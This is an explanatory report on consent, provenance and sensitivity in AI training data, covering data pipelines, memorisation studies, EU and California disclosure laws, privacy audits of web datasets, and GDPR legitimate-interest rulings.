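# Consent, provenance and sensitivity in AI training data: public web, institutional datasets and private records

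## How training data moves from a source to a model

Training data are the text, images, records or other examples from which an AI model learns its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output for a given input. A new model's parameters start out random. Training software feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the expected one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The model's abilities come from these examples, as does some of the information it can reveal.

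The examples come from three kinds of source. Publicly available data are data that anyone can access without special permission, such as a recipe on a food blog, though legal definitions are narrower and vary. Institutional datasets are those that a non-profit, university, library or public body has assembled and released, openly or under conditions, such as the complete copies of Wikipedia that its non-profit operator offers for download. Private records are data that an organisation holds about its patients, customers or users and does not make public, such as a bank's list of a customer's card payments or a company's chat logs. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), cites a help page on which OpenAI tells users that it uses their ChatGPT conversations for further training unless they opt out.

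A record can move from private files to the public web and then into an institutional dataset. A CV emailed to an employer is a private record. If the employer's website exposes it, anyone can reach it, and a university team that scrapes the page adds the CV to an institutional dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found CVs and credit card numbers in DataComp CommonPool, a research dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web.

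In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national privacy authorities, distinguishes first-party data from third-party data. An organisation collects first-party data from the people concerned and gets third-party data in some other way, such as from a data broker or by web scraping (the automated copying of web pages). The category depends on who holds the data, so a doctor's note can be first-party data for the hospital and third-party data for the company that buys it.

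### The steps of the pipeline

Few developers publish details of how they process their data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of documents that remained after each stage of preparing the training data for the institute's Olmo 3 language models.

The first step is collection, usually by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it reaches. The Olmo team ran its own crawler for academic PDFs but, like most developers, took ordinary web pages from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and stores the results. It used 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Each snapshot stores pages as they were on the day they were crawled, so editing or deleting the original later does not change the archived copy.

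Extraction then pulls the useful part out of the stored page. For text, this is the main body, without menus or layout code. For images, CommonPool pairs the web address of each picture with its alt text, the short description that site owners write for people who cannot see the image, and uses that description as a caption.

Filtering removes documents the developer does not want. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.8 billion after removing pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text. A related step, cleaning, deletes only parts of a document, such as "next" buttons and like counters. The Copyright Office points out that the deleted parts sometimes include the name of the author or owner.

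The team removed duplicates in three passes. It first computed a short fingerprint from each document's text and used matching fingerprints to find and discard exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents. It then looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version in each group. That version may not be the original. If an aggregator reposted a newspaper story and the crawler visited the aggregator last, the team kept the aggregator's copy instead of the newspaper's. The third pass cut long passages that recurred across documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

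Other pipelines use the same operations, though not always in the same order. *CuraWeb* (2026) documents a pipeline that removed exact copies before applying a blocklist of spam and adult sites, which cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion before the blocklist was used. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a commercial-scale run over Common Crawl data up to October 2025. The steps were extraction, rule-based cleaning, removal of duplicates and, last, a quality check of the remaining data by language models.

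Mixing sets how much of each source the model trains on. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 76% came from Common Crawl, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from computer code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The mix drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with.

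Pretraining is the long training run on this mix, in which the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The Olmo team followed it with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. Much of that text was synthetic, including nearly six billion tokens of question-and-answer items derived from Reddit posts, so a model can be trained on reworded versions of what Reddit users wrote. Fine-tuning comes last and uses far smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions.

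The Copyright Office observes that anyone who has a model's parameters can resume training it with other data. Meta published the parameters of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia each trained them further to make their own products. Information about what a model was trained on may therefore be split among two or three companies, none of which has all of it.

### The people along the way

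Hong and colleagues name the parties involved. If a photographer takes a picture of a woman at a market stall, and an agency posts it online to advertise the photographer's work, eight parties can be involved.

| Role | What the party does | For the market photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Is the person whom the data are about | The woman at the stall |
| Data owner | Usually made the work, and holds the copyright | The photographer |
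| Data uploader | Puts the item online | The agency |
| Site host | Runs the website and sets its terms of use | A portfolio website |
| Web archiver | Crawls the web and stores the pages | Common Crawl |
| Dataset curator | Selects and formats items from the archive | A university team |
| Dataset distributor | Hosts the dataset for others to download | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models |
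| Model developer | Downloads the dataset and trains a model on it | A start-up |

One person can fill several of these roles. Someone who posts a self-portrait on a website they run themselves is subject, owner, uploader and host at once, which makes any permission they give simpler. In the market example, the woman may not know that the picture is online. The first four parties acted without training in mind, and the start-up deals with none of them. It may not even get the picture from the distributor. CommonPool's curators released a table of web addresses and captions, with a script that downloads each image from its address if it is still online.

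Hong and colleagues add a few more roles. The most useful is the model subject, a person the finished model makes a decision about, such as a job applicant it screens. That person may not appear in the training data.

### Authorisation, sensitivity and provenance

For any item in this chain, one can ask whether the developer may use it (authorisation), how much harm its use could do (sensitivity), and whether anyone can show where it came from (provenance). Authorisation covers any recognised permission, including the data subject's consent (an informed and voluntary agreement to a particular use), a copyright licence, or a statute that allows the use without anyone's agreement. Provenance is the record of an item's origin, the permission that came with it, and what people have done to it since.

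People often confuse the three, most commonly by assuming that anyone may use a page that anyone can open. The Copyright Office warns against this assumption, noting that "publicly available" may simply mean "available on the internet".

Consent, provenance and sensitivity vary independently. Books3 is a collection of 196,640 books that its compiler drew from an unauthorised file-sharing source and that several developers have trained on. Most of the collection has low sensitivity because published novels contain few secrets, and its origin is well known, but it was used without permission. When a patient signs a form that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on her chest scan, the scan is highly sensitive, but its use is authorised and its provenance is clear. A recipe that has spread across forty blogs is harmless, and its author may well have wanted everyone to have it, but nobody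 can now identify the author.

Sensitivity also depends on the type of document, not just the facts in it. When the Olmo team (Ettinger and colleagues) screened its PDFs for personal information, it noticed that a conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer. Authors publish papers to be read, so deleting them would make no sense, but a model plainly should not train on a bank statement. The team therefore asked whether each type of document was meant for public dissemination. It had one language model read the first page of each PDF for sensitive details and another classify the document's type, and removed 4.9% of the files on that basis.

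That method works to some extent because a reader can partly judge sensitivity from the item itself. Authorisation is harder to judge because a bare text file seldom shows who wrote it or on what terms. A developer who has lost the provenance has therefore usually lost the means of checking permission as well. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) write that developers commonly bundle data from many places without tracking the original sources, what the creators intended or which licence applies. They argue that the problem is worst in "datasets-of-datasets", which merge hundreds of earlier collections.

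### What stays in the model

Models sometimes retain particular training examples, so that someone can reproduce or detect them. This is called memorisation, and because of it, questions about consent, provenance and sensitivity concern more than the people who hold the datasets. Each adjustment during training pushes the model towards outputs that resemble the current example. The model usually learns general patterns this way, such as grammar, but nothing in the procedure keeps the patterns general, and occasionally it learns a specific passage.

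AI companies have disputed how much models memorise. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, while OpenAI conceded that memorisation occurs but called it rare and unintended. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of individual books. The researchers gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is normally tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of each token. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. Across 14 models and 200 books, most models had memorised little of most books. However, Llama 3.1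 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel, and the researchers regenerated the *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from its opening words. These results support OpenAI's description of memorisation as rare for most books, but contradict Google's claim that a model contains no copy.

To test what makes a model memorise a passage, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained matched pairs of models, one on an ordinary corpus and one on the same corpus with book passages, invented biographies and other texts inserted up to 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and fell when the surrounding corpus was five times larger. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Removing duplicates should therefore lower the risk of memorisation, and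 repeating the best documents should raise it somewhat.

Reproduction alone does not prove memorisation, since a capable model can complete a predictable phrase without having trained on it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages that were not in that data. When the test required only ten tokens, the model completed the passages outside its training data about 24% as often as those in it. A failed attempt at extraction is even less conclusive, because a model can train on a text without retaining it, or retain it without reproducing it in response to a particular prompt.

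### Copyright and data protection

Two bodies of law apply to an item throughout this process, and they protect different people. Copyright protects authors, and covers how they express something but not the facts themselves. Data protection law protects data subjects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, regardless of who wrote it down. In the case of the market photograph, copyright ordinarily gives a claim to the photographer but not to the woman, while data protection law gives her a claim regardless of who owns the picture. A licence from the photographer does not affect her claim, and she cannot license the photograph by consenting to its use.

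Wei and colleagues also trained models on varied paraphrases of the invented biographies, and could still extract the personal details from the models. Rewording a text may put it out of reach of a copyright claim, but it doesn't protect the person described if the model can still supply their birthday and email address.

The legal consequences also differ between copyright and data protection law. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that a model which holds most of a book may itself count as an infringing copy, and that a US court could order its destruction, as courts have done with pirated DVDs. Under the GDPR, the EDPB accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and considers the model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining them, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. National authorities have to decide that case by case.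 An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR as long as its operation involves no personal data, even if its developer broke the law in training it.

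## How AI developers classify and disclose their sources

Outsiders learn what went into a model mainly from what its developer publishes. Most developers publish only a list of broad categories, usually in a system card or model card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards at its release. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* lists "publicly available information from the internet", "public and private datasets" and synthetic data, which AI models generate. Google's list for Gemini 3 Pro includes synthetic data and whatever the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes that phrase in criticizing the large developers' disclosures. The phrase could cover both a purchased photo archive and material made by Google's own engineers, which raise different questions about permission.

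"Publicly available" is the least informative of these terms because it doesn't indicate whether anyone agreed to the use. It can cover a table of government statistics, a forum post about somebody's divorce and a pirated novel.

Developers used to publish more about their training data. The think tank Open Future noted in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) that OpenAI gave the exact composition of GPT-3's training data but nothing similar for GPT-4, and it blames competition for the change. The Allen Institute for AI still publishes detailed figures, as it did for Olmo 3.

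### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission released the form providers must fill in, the *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The summary should help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law.

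The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and the duty also covers open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* states that a provider must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, by the day the model enters the EU market. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added. Tracing the data behind such a model therefore takes at least two summaries.

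OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed example of the form. The form starts with the size of the data, and for text the provider ticks one of three boxes: under one billion tokens, one billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens and a corpus a thousandth of that size would both fall in the middle box. Open Future, which had proposed exact figures, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

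The provider then goes through its sources, and the detail it owes varies a good deal:

- **Public datasets:** the names of the large ones and a general description of the rest.
- **Data licensed from rightsholders:** only whether such licences exist, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio.
- **Other private datasets from third parties:** the names of any that are already publicly known, and a general description of the others.
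- **Crawled pages:** the crawler's name, purpose and behaviour, the period of collection, the type of content, and a summary of the most relevant domain names. A requirement to list the "top 10 percent" caused confusion about its scope, as reported in MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.
- **User data:** whether the provider trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other services, and which services.
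- **Synthetic data:** which models generated it.
- **Anything else:** a description in the provider's own words.

Two other fields cover how the provider respects opt-outs and removes illegal content. The form requires the least detail about licensed and private data, which outsiders have no other way to examine. By contrast, anyone can download and search Common Crawl.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

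Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, follows the same form as OpenAI's.

| Source | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names Common Crawl | Names Common Crawl, and mentions datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face | Which snapshots; whether authors and data subjects agreed |
| Licensed data | "Broad partnerships" | "Yes" | Who granted the licences, and whether they asked the people in the data |
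| Other private datasets | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | "Diverse domains and content types" | Who supplied them, and whether they include personal records |
| Crawled pages | Kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, such as "math sites" | Which sites |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions, after feedback or permission | How many conversations, and whom they mention |
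| Synthetic data | Its own models, including GPT-5.6, and specialised internal and third-party models | Speech-to-text, language and vision-language models | What material the models worked from |
| Other | Data that staff and contractors created | "Acquired physical texts" | For the texts, which titles, and whether the authors agreed |

The summaries disclose some new information. Anthropic trains on physical texts and may use data from its employees' work with internal models. OpenAI trained on more than a million hours each of audio and video, and consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. OpenAI says its crawled data begins in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages.

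Most of the other disclosures are of little use to authors or data subjects. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reviewed the summaries available in early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most did not say which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl changes with every crawl, so without the version, a site owner cannot check whether a page that was online for six months ended up in the data. The lab also objected to vague wording, such as Anthropic's statement that its crawler follows the instructions in a site's robots.txt file "where appropriate".

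By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 public summaries of the training content of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It also listed 46 models that the lab believed needed a summary but for which it had found none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*.

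| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

These grades are one group's judgement, but readers can easily confirm from the documents that website names and crawl versions are missing. Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative are both far smaller than Google and received high marks, so it is hard to argue that a good summary costs too much to write.

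Stanford researchers use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score AI companies on how much they disclose. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that training data remained among the most opaque subjects in the December 2025 edition, particularly how companies acquire the data and what characteristics it has. That edition came out before California's training data transparency law took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the EU's.

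### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission could not punish developers who ignored the duty to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary in March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press). That month, an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, according to *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

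Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowing.

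The European Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said these developers had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to reply. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating compliance.

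The prospect of fines has probably persuaded some companies to publish summaries, since OpenAI, Google and xAI now all have them. Judging by the grades, it has done less to improve their content. Under Recital 108 of the Act, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has met the duty but does not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance, so a complete summary is not evidence that the training was lawful.

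### California's AB 2013 and the case for secrecy

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data and whether they include synthetic data, personal information or copyrighted material. The EU form has no separate fields for the last two.

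Developers' disclosures in California have been no more specific than those in Europe. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Orr points out that it does not tell copyright holders whether their work is included. An illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection period, but Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

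xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that training datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Developers spend heavily to find good data, the company added in a later motion, and the state would be taking the results without compensation. It also called the law too vague, and objected that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

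In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI put its appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California's attorney general defends the law as a regulation of commercial speech that gives consumers facts they need to choose between models.

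The trade secret argument is strongest for decisions that take skill and money, such as which documents to repeat and in what proportions to mix the sources. The EU form has no field for either. The argument is weaker for the identity of the sources, since much of that material belongs to other people. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from others. CAIDP also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. But their disclosures are too general to show much about whether a detailed one would do harm.

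Avoiding lawsuits is a less respectable motive for secrecy, though probably a powerful one. A list of crawled domains identifies possible plaintiffs, and Orr argues that copyright suits have encouraged developers to keep quiet. Developers can't always keep their sources secret once a case is under way, but this helps only those who can afford to sue. When Meta told the plaintiffs in one suit that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

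Developers can also cite security concerns, since someone who knows which sites a company crawls could plant misleading text there. That is a reason to withhold the names of small, easily edited sites, but not to hide whether a dataset came with a licence.

Some critics doubt that more detail would achieve much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by a group at Stanford, compares these rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. Orr wants developers to explain why they chose their data and how their crawlers select pages, because a list of contents alone gives people little basis for contesting those choices. That may be right for someone studying bias, but a list of domains would serve a novelist well if she wants to know whether her website is in the data.

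### Conversations with chatbots

Chat logs fit poorly into the category of private records. Unlike hospital notes, which patients don't write themselves, a chat log is partly written by the user, and the rest is synthetic text from the model. The user may also paste in a news article from the public web, a colleague's confidential draft or a relative's diagnosis. She can consent to the use of her own words, but not on behalf of the colleague or the relative.

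OpenAI trains on users' conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions if the user sends feedback or "otherwise chooses to allow" it. This wording suggests an opt-in policy, but Anthropic's summary does not explain how users are given the choice, and the wording might also cover a switch that is already on when the user first sees it. Users may also not expect that clicking the thumbs-down button to complain about a wrong answer may make the chat available for training.

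The EU form handles user chats awkwardly because it splits them across two questions. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained on interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" for its other products, which it said included ChatGPT. It probably answered "no" to the first question because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra, so the conversations were with earlier models. A reader who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats. Anthropic answered "yes" to both questions.

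Business customers get different terms. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an independent profile of the model, OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, unless the customer opts in. OpenAI may train by default on a money problem that someone describes to ChatGPT, but if she types the same words into a bank's assistant built on the API, OpenAI may not train on them unless the bank has agreed. The bank makes that choice, and the person using the assistant may not know which company's model it runs on.

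## What "publicly available" means, and the private data found on the web

Developers often describe their training data as "publicly available", a phrase with at least four meanings. In the weakest sense, a page is technically reachable if anyone can open it without a password or special permission. This includes a folder of scans that a clinic's server exposes by accident. In a stricter sense, a page is lawfully published if whoever put it online had the right to do so, as when a newspaper reports a car crash and names the driver. The driver may not have wanted this published, so a third sense covers only what the data subject made public, such as the driver's own blog post about the crash. The narrowest sense covers only material that its publisher intended for any reuse.

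| Item on the open web | Technically reachable | Lawfully published | Made public by the data subject | Intended for any reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical photograph that leaked from a doctor's files | Yes | No | No | No |
| Newspaper report that names a driver in a crash | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CV on the applicant's own website | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-portrait that the photographer has released into the public domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

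A crawler can test only whether a page is reachable, because the server either sends the page or refuses the request. Other questions about whether material is public depend on facts that the file seldom contains, such as how a photograph left a clinic. A CV posted online is an awkward case because its author wanted strangers to read it, save it and forward it to colleagues, but probably never thought about AI training.

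### Exemptions in California and Oregon, and none in the EU

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over the personal information that businesses hold about them, including rights to see and delete it. The Act does not count "publicly available" information as personal information. According to Hong and colleagues, this exclusion covered only government records in 2018, but an amendment that took effect in 2023 added information that a business has a "reasonable basis to believe" the person lawfully made public, or that appeared lawfully in widely distributed media. Posts that a person restricted to a particular audience stay protected, as do biometric data, such as face measurements, that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

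Oregon's law, in force since July 2024, similarly excludes government records, widely distributed media and whatever people have made public themselves. It differs more from California's law in whom it covers. California's applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $25 million in yearly revenue, so it may not cover academics who compile a dataset, though it probably covers a large company that trains on it. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and also covers non-profits that process the data of 100,000 Oregonians.

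The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. A name or a face is personal data wherever a company finds it, and the company needs a legal basis to use it. The company must also specify its purpose and collect no more than that purpose requires, which is hard to reconcile with gathering billions of images in case they prove useful. Companies outside the EU have to comply if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there.

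If a woman writes about her divorce on an open blog, a company that scrapes the post can probably treat it as exempt from privacy law in California, but not in the EU. If her sister writes the post, it is less clear whether California's exemption applies, because the woman did not make the information public herself. The exemption then depends on what the company had reason to believe, but a company that scrapes billions of pages forms no belief about any one of them. If courts let it presume that every page without a password is lawfully public, the exemption will in practice cover everything a scraper can technically reach.

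### Contextual integrity

Many privacy scholars hold that information keeps some protection after it becomes public. The best-known theory of this kind is contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, not by whether the information is "public" or "private" in some absolute sense. Her judgement depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor in confidence how much she drinks, the doctor can tell a liver specialist without breaking the norms of medicine, but can't tell the patient's employer.

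The theory explains why people object to some uses of pages that anyone can open. A man who describes his depression on an open forum expects other members and the occasional stranger to read it. He also has some protection from what legal scholars call practical obscurity, which means that the post is accessible but few people will ever find it or connect it with his other posts. A scraper that gathers everything in one place removes that protection. Hong and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a company that copied photographs from social media to build a face recognition database. Regulators in several countries found this unlawful, and the fines ran into millions.

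Critics object that norms are unclear for new uses. When someone posted on a forum in 2009, there was no norm about training language models. Training arguably breaks the forum's norms because it brings in a new recipient with a new purpose, but search engines did the same when they first appeared, and most people now accept them. If instead no norm forbids training, the theory offers no protection just when a new technology arrives.

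Nissenbaum answers that a departure from established norms creates only a presumption against the new practice. Its defenders can overcome that presumption by showing that the practice serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old norms did. This is a reasonable procedure, but people can still disagree about the practice's effects. Training on the depression forum might produce a chatbot that gives better advice, or it might make members afraid to post, and nobody can settle in advance which effect is larger. We can use the theory to reach a firm conclusion about Clearview AI or a leaked medical file, but for an ordinary blog post it mostly helps us find good questions to ask.

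### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues tried to find out how much of the data in DataComp CommonPool, a research dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, is private in one of these senses. Its curators had warned that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". They had filtered out images and text that their software flagged as unsafe, and had added a tool that blurs faces. The audit tested how well such measures protect people.

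The researchers examined 12.8 million samples, or 0.1% of the dataset. They adapted detection techniques from earlier privacy research to find likely personal information, and checked items by hand. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images in the full dataset show people's résumés. They also estimated that the blurring tool misses real human faces in at least 100 million images.

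These numbers are large in absolute terms but small as shares of the dataset. The résumé estimate comes to about one image in 94,000, so casual inspection will almost never reveal such documents. A curator who looked through 1,000 random images would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a résumé. Missed faces appear in about one image in 128, so the same sample should contain about eight images with them.

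The curators could have foreseen the missed faces, because they had compared their detection software, SCRFD, with a commercial product from Amazon. SCRFD found 90.5% of the faces in the test, and Amazon's product found 93.8%. About a quarter of the areas SCRFD marked were not faces. Hong and colleagues suggest that the curators chose SCRFD because it was fast and free. Amazon's product would have reduced the problem, but missing 6% of faces still exposes a great many people in a dataset this big.

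Anyone who downloads CommonPool can also turn blurring off with a setting. The dataset includes the position of every detected face, which the download script uses for blurring, and a user can extract the faces with the same coordinates. Models that the curators trained on blurred images could still predict race and gender much better than chance. The curators thought the models might be using clues outside the face, or that the tool had missed some faces. The audit confirms that the tool missed many, though both explanations may be true. Still, blurring has little downside for developers, since models trained with and without it scored about the same on the curators' benchmarks.

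The audit's 0.1% sample gives a good estimate of common items, such as faces, but a rougher one of rare items. Checking by hand removes false alarms but cannot recover documents the search missed, so the true totals could be well above the researchers' minimums. Each download includes only the images still online that day, so the audited images differ somewhat from those earlier users received. An image of a résumé seldom shows whether the applicant posted it or a recruiter leaked it.

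The audit also does not show that any model has memorised these documents, and nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models trained on CommonPool. Its curators intended it for academic research, but users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and some wrote in the project's public forum that they were downloading them for a company. CommonPool also overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset used to train the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen.

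### A patient's photographs in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a table of about five billion web addresses and captions that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. That year an artist discovered that it linked to photographs of her face that a doctor had taken for her medical file. She had agreed to the photographs as part of her treatment, but not to their publication or their use in training image generators.

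Hong and colleagues recount that when the patient asked for the pictures to be removed, one of LAION's authors replied that this was up to the website hosting them, because the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". That was literally true, and if the host deleted the file, later users of the dataset would not get the picture.

That answer is still weak, because the patient had not put the photographs online and had no relationship with whoever had. LAION could have deleted a few rows from its table, so that later users could not find the pictures through the dataset even if the host refused to remove them. Neither LAION's deletion nor the host's would have removed copies that people had already downloaded. LAION had argued that its search tool let people find their own pictures and ask for removal, but this puts the work on the person harmed, who must first suspect that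 their pictures are there. Anyone else could use the same tool to look for personal information about strangers.

The photographs were publicly available only in the sense that a crawler could reach them. Training on them would also clearly violate contextual integrity, because the patient sat for them in confidence. The case is hard because a developer's software receives them in the same form as any other portrait on the web. A company that trains on billions of images cannot perfectly follow a rule against training on leaked medical records, so the law has to set a tolerance for mistakes.

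### Legitimate interest

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. Consent is one, but a company that scrapes the web can't ask millions of strangers for it. Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the person's interests do not outweigh the company's. The European Data Protection Board explained how this applies to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, and again in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted in July for public consultation. Both documents use a three-step test, and a developer must pass every step.

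1. **The interest must be legitimate.** It has to be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that answers customers' questions in Dutch can qualify. Collecting data because some use for it may turn up later cannot.
2. **The processing must be necessary.** If the company could build an equally good chatbot in a less intrusive way, for instance with synthetic data or far fewer personal details, it has to do that instead.
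3. **The person's interests must not override the company's.** This balancing test weighs the possible harm to people, what they could reasonably expect, and any safeguards the company has added.

Public availability matters in the balancing test but does not decide it. Other factors in Opinion 28/2024 include whether people actually know their data are online, what privacy settings the site offered and their relationship with the company. These factors are similar to Nissenbaum's. They support a company's use of a novelist's public interview but weigh against its use of a teenager's old forum posts.

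Safeguards can tip the balance. The EDPB suggests that developers define precisely what they want to collect, and leave out websites that typically contain certain kinds of data or that clearly oppose scraping, usually through a robots.txt file. They can then filter the collected data or replace some of it with synthetic data. They must also tell people about the scraping, though not individually if that would take disproportionate effort.

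The test is flexible, so a regulator can demand more from a company that scrapes dating profiles than from one that scrapes recipes. But the developer carries out the assessment itself, nobody can quantify the interests being weighed, and two competent lawyers can reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta

A German court applied the test to AI training in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The consumer protection organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, which the court refused on 23 May.

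The court accepted that developing AI is a legitimate interest. It also considered the training necessary, because Meta needed large amounts of data, could not reliably anonymise all of it, and had no equally effective alternative. In the balancing test, the court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only posts that users had set to public, which search engines could also find. Meta had also told users of its plans months in advance, and they could keep their posts out of the training by objecting or making them private.

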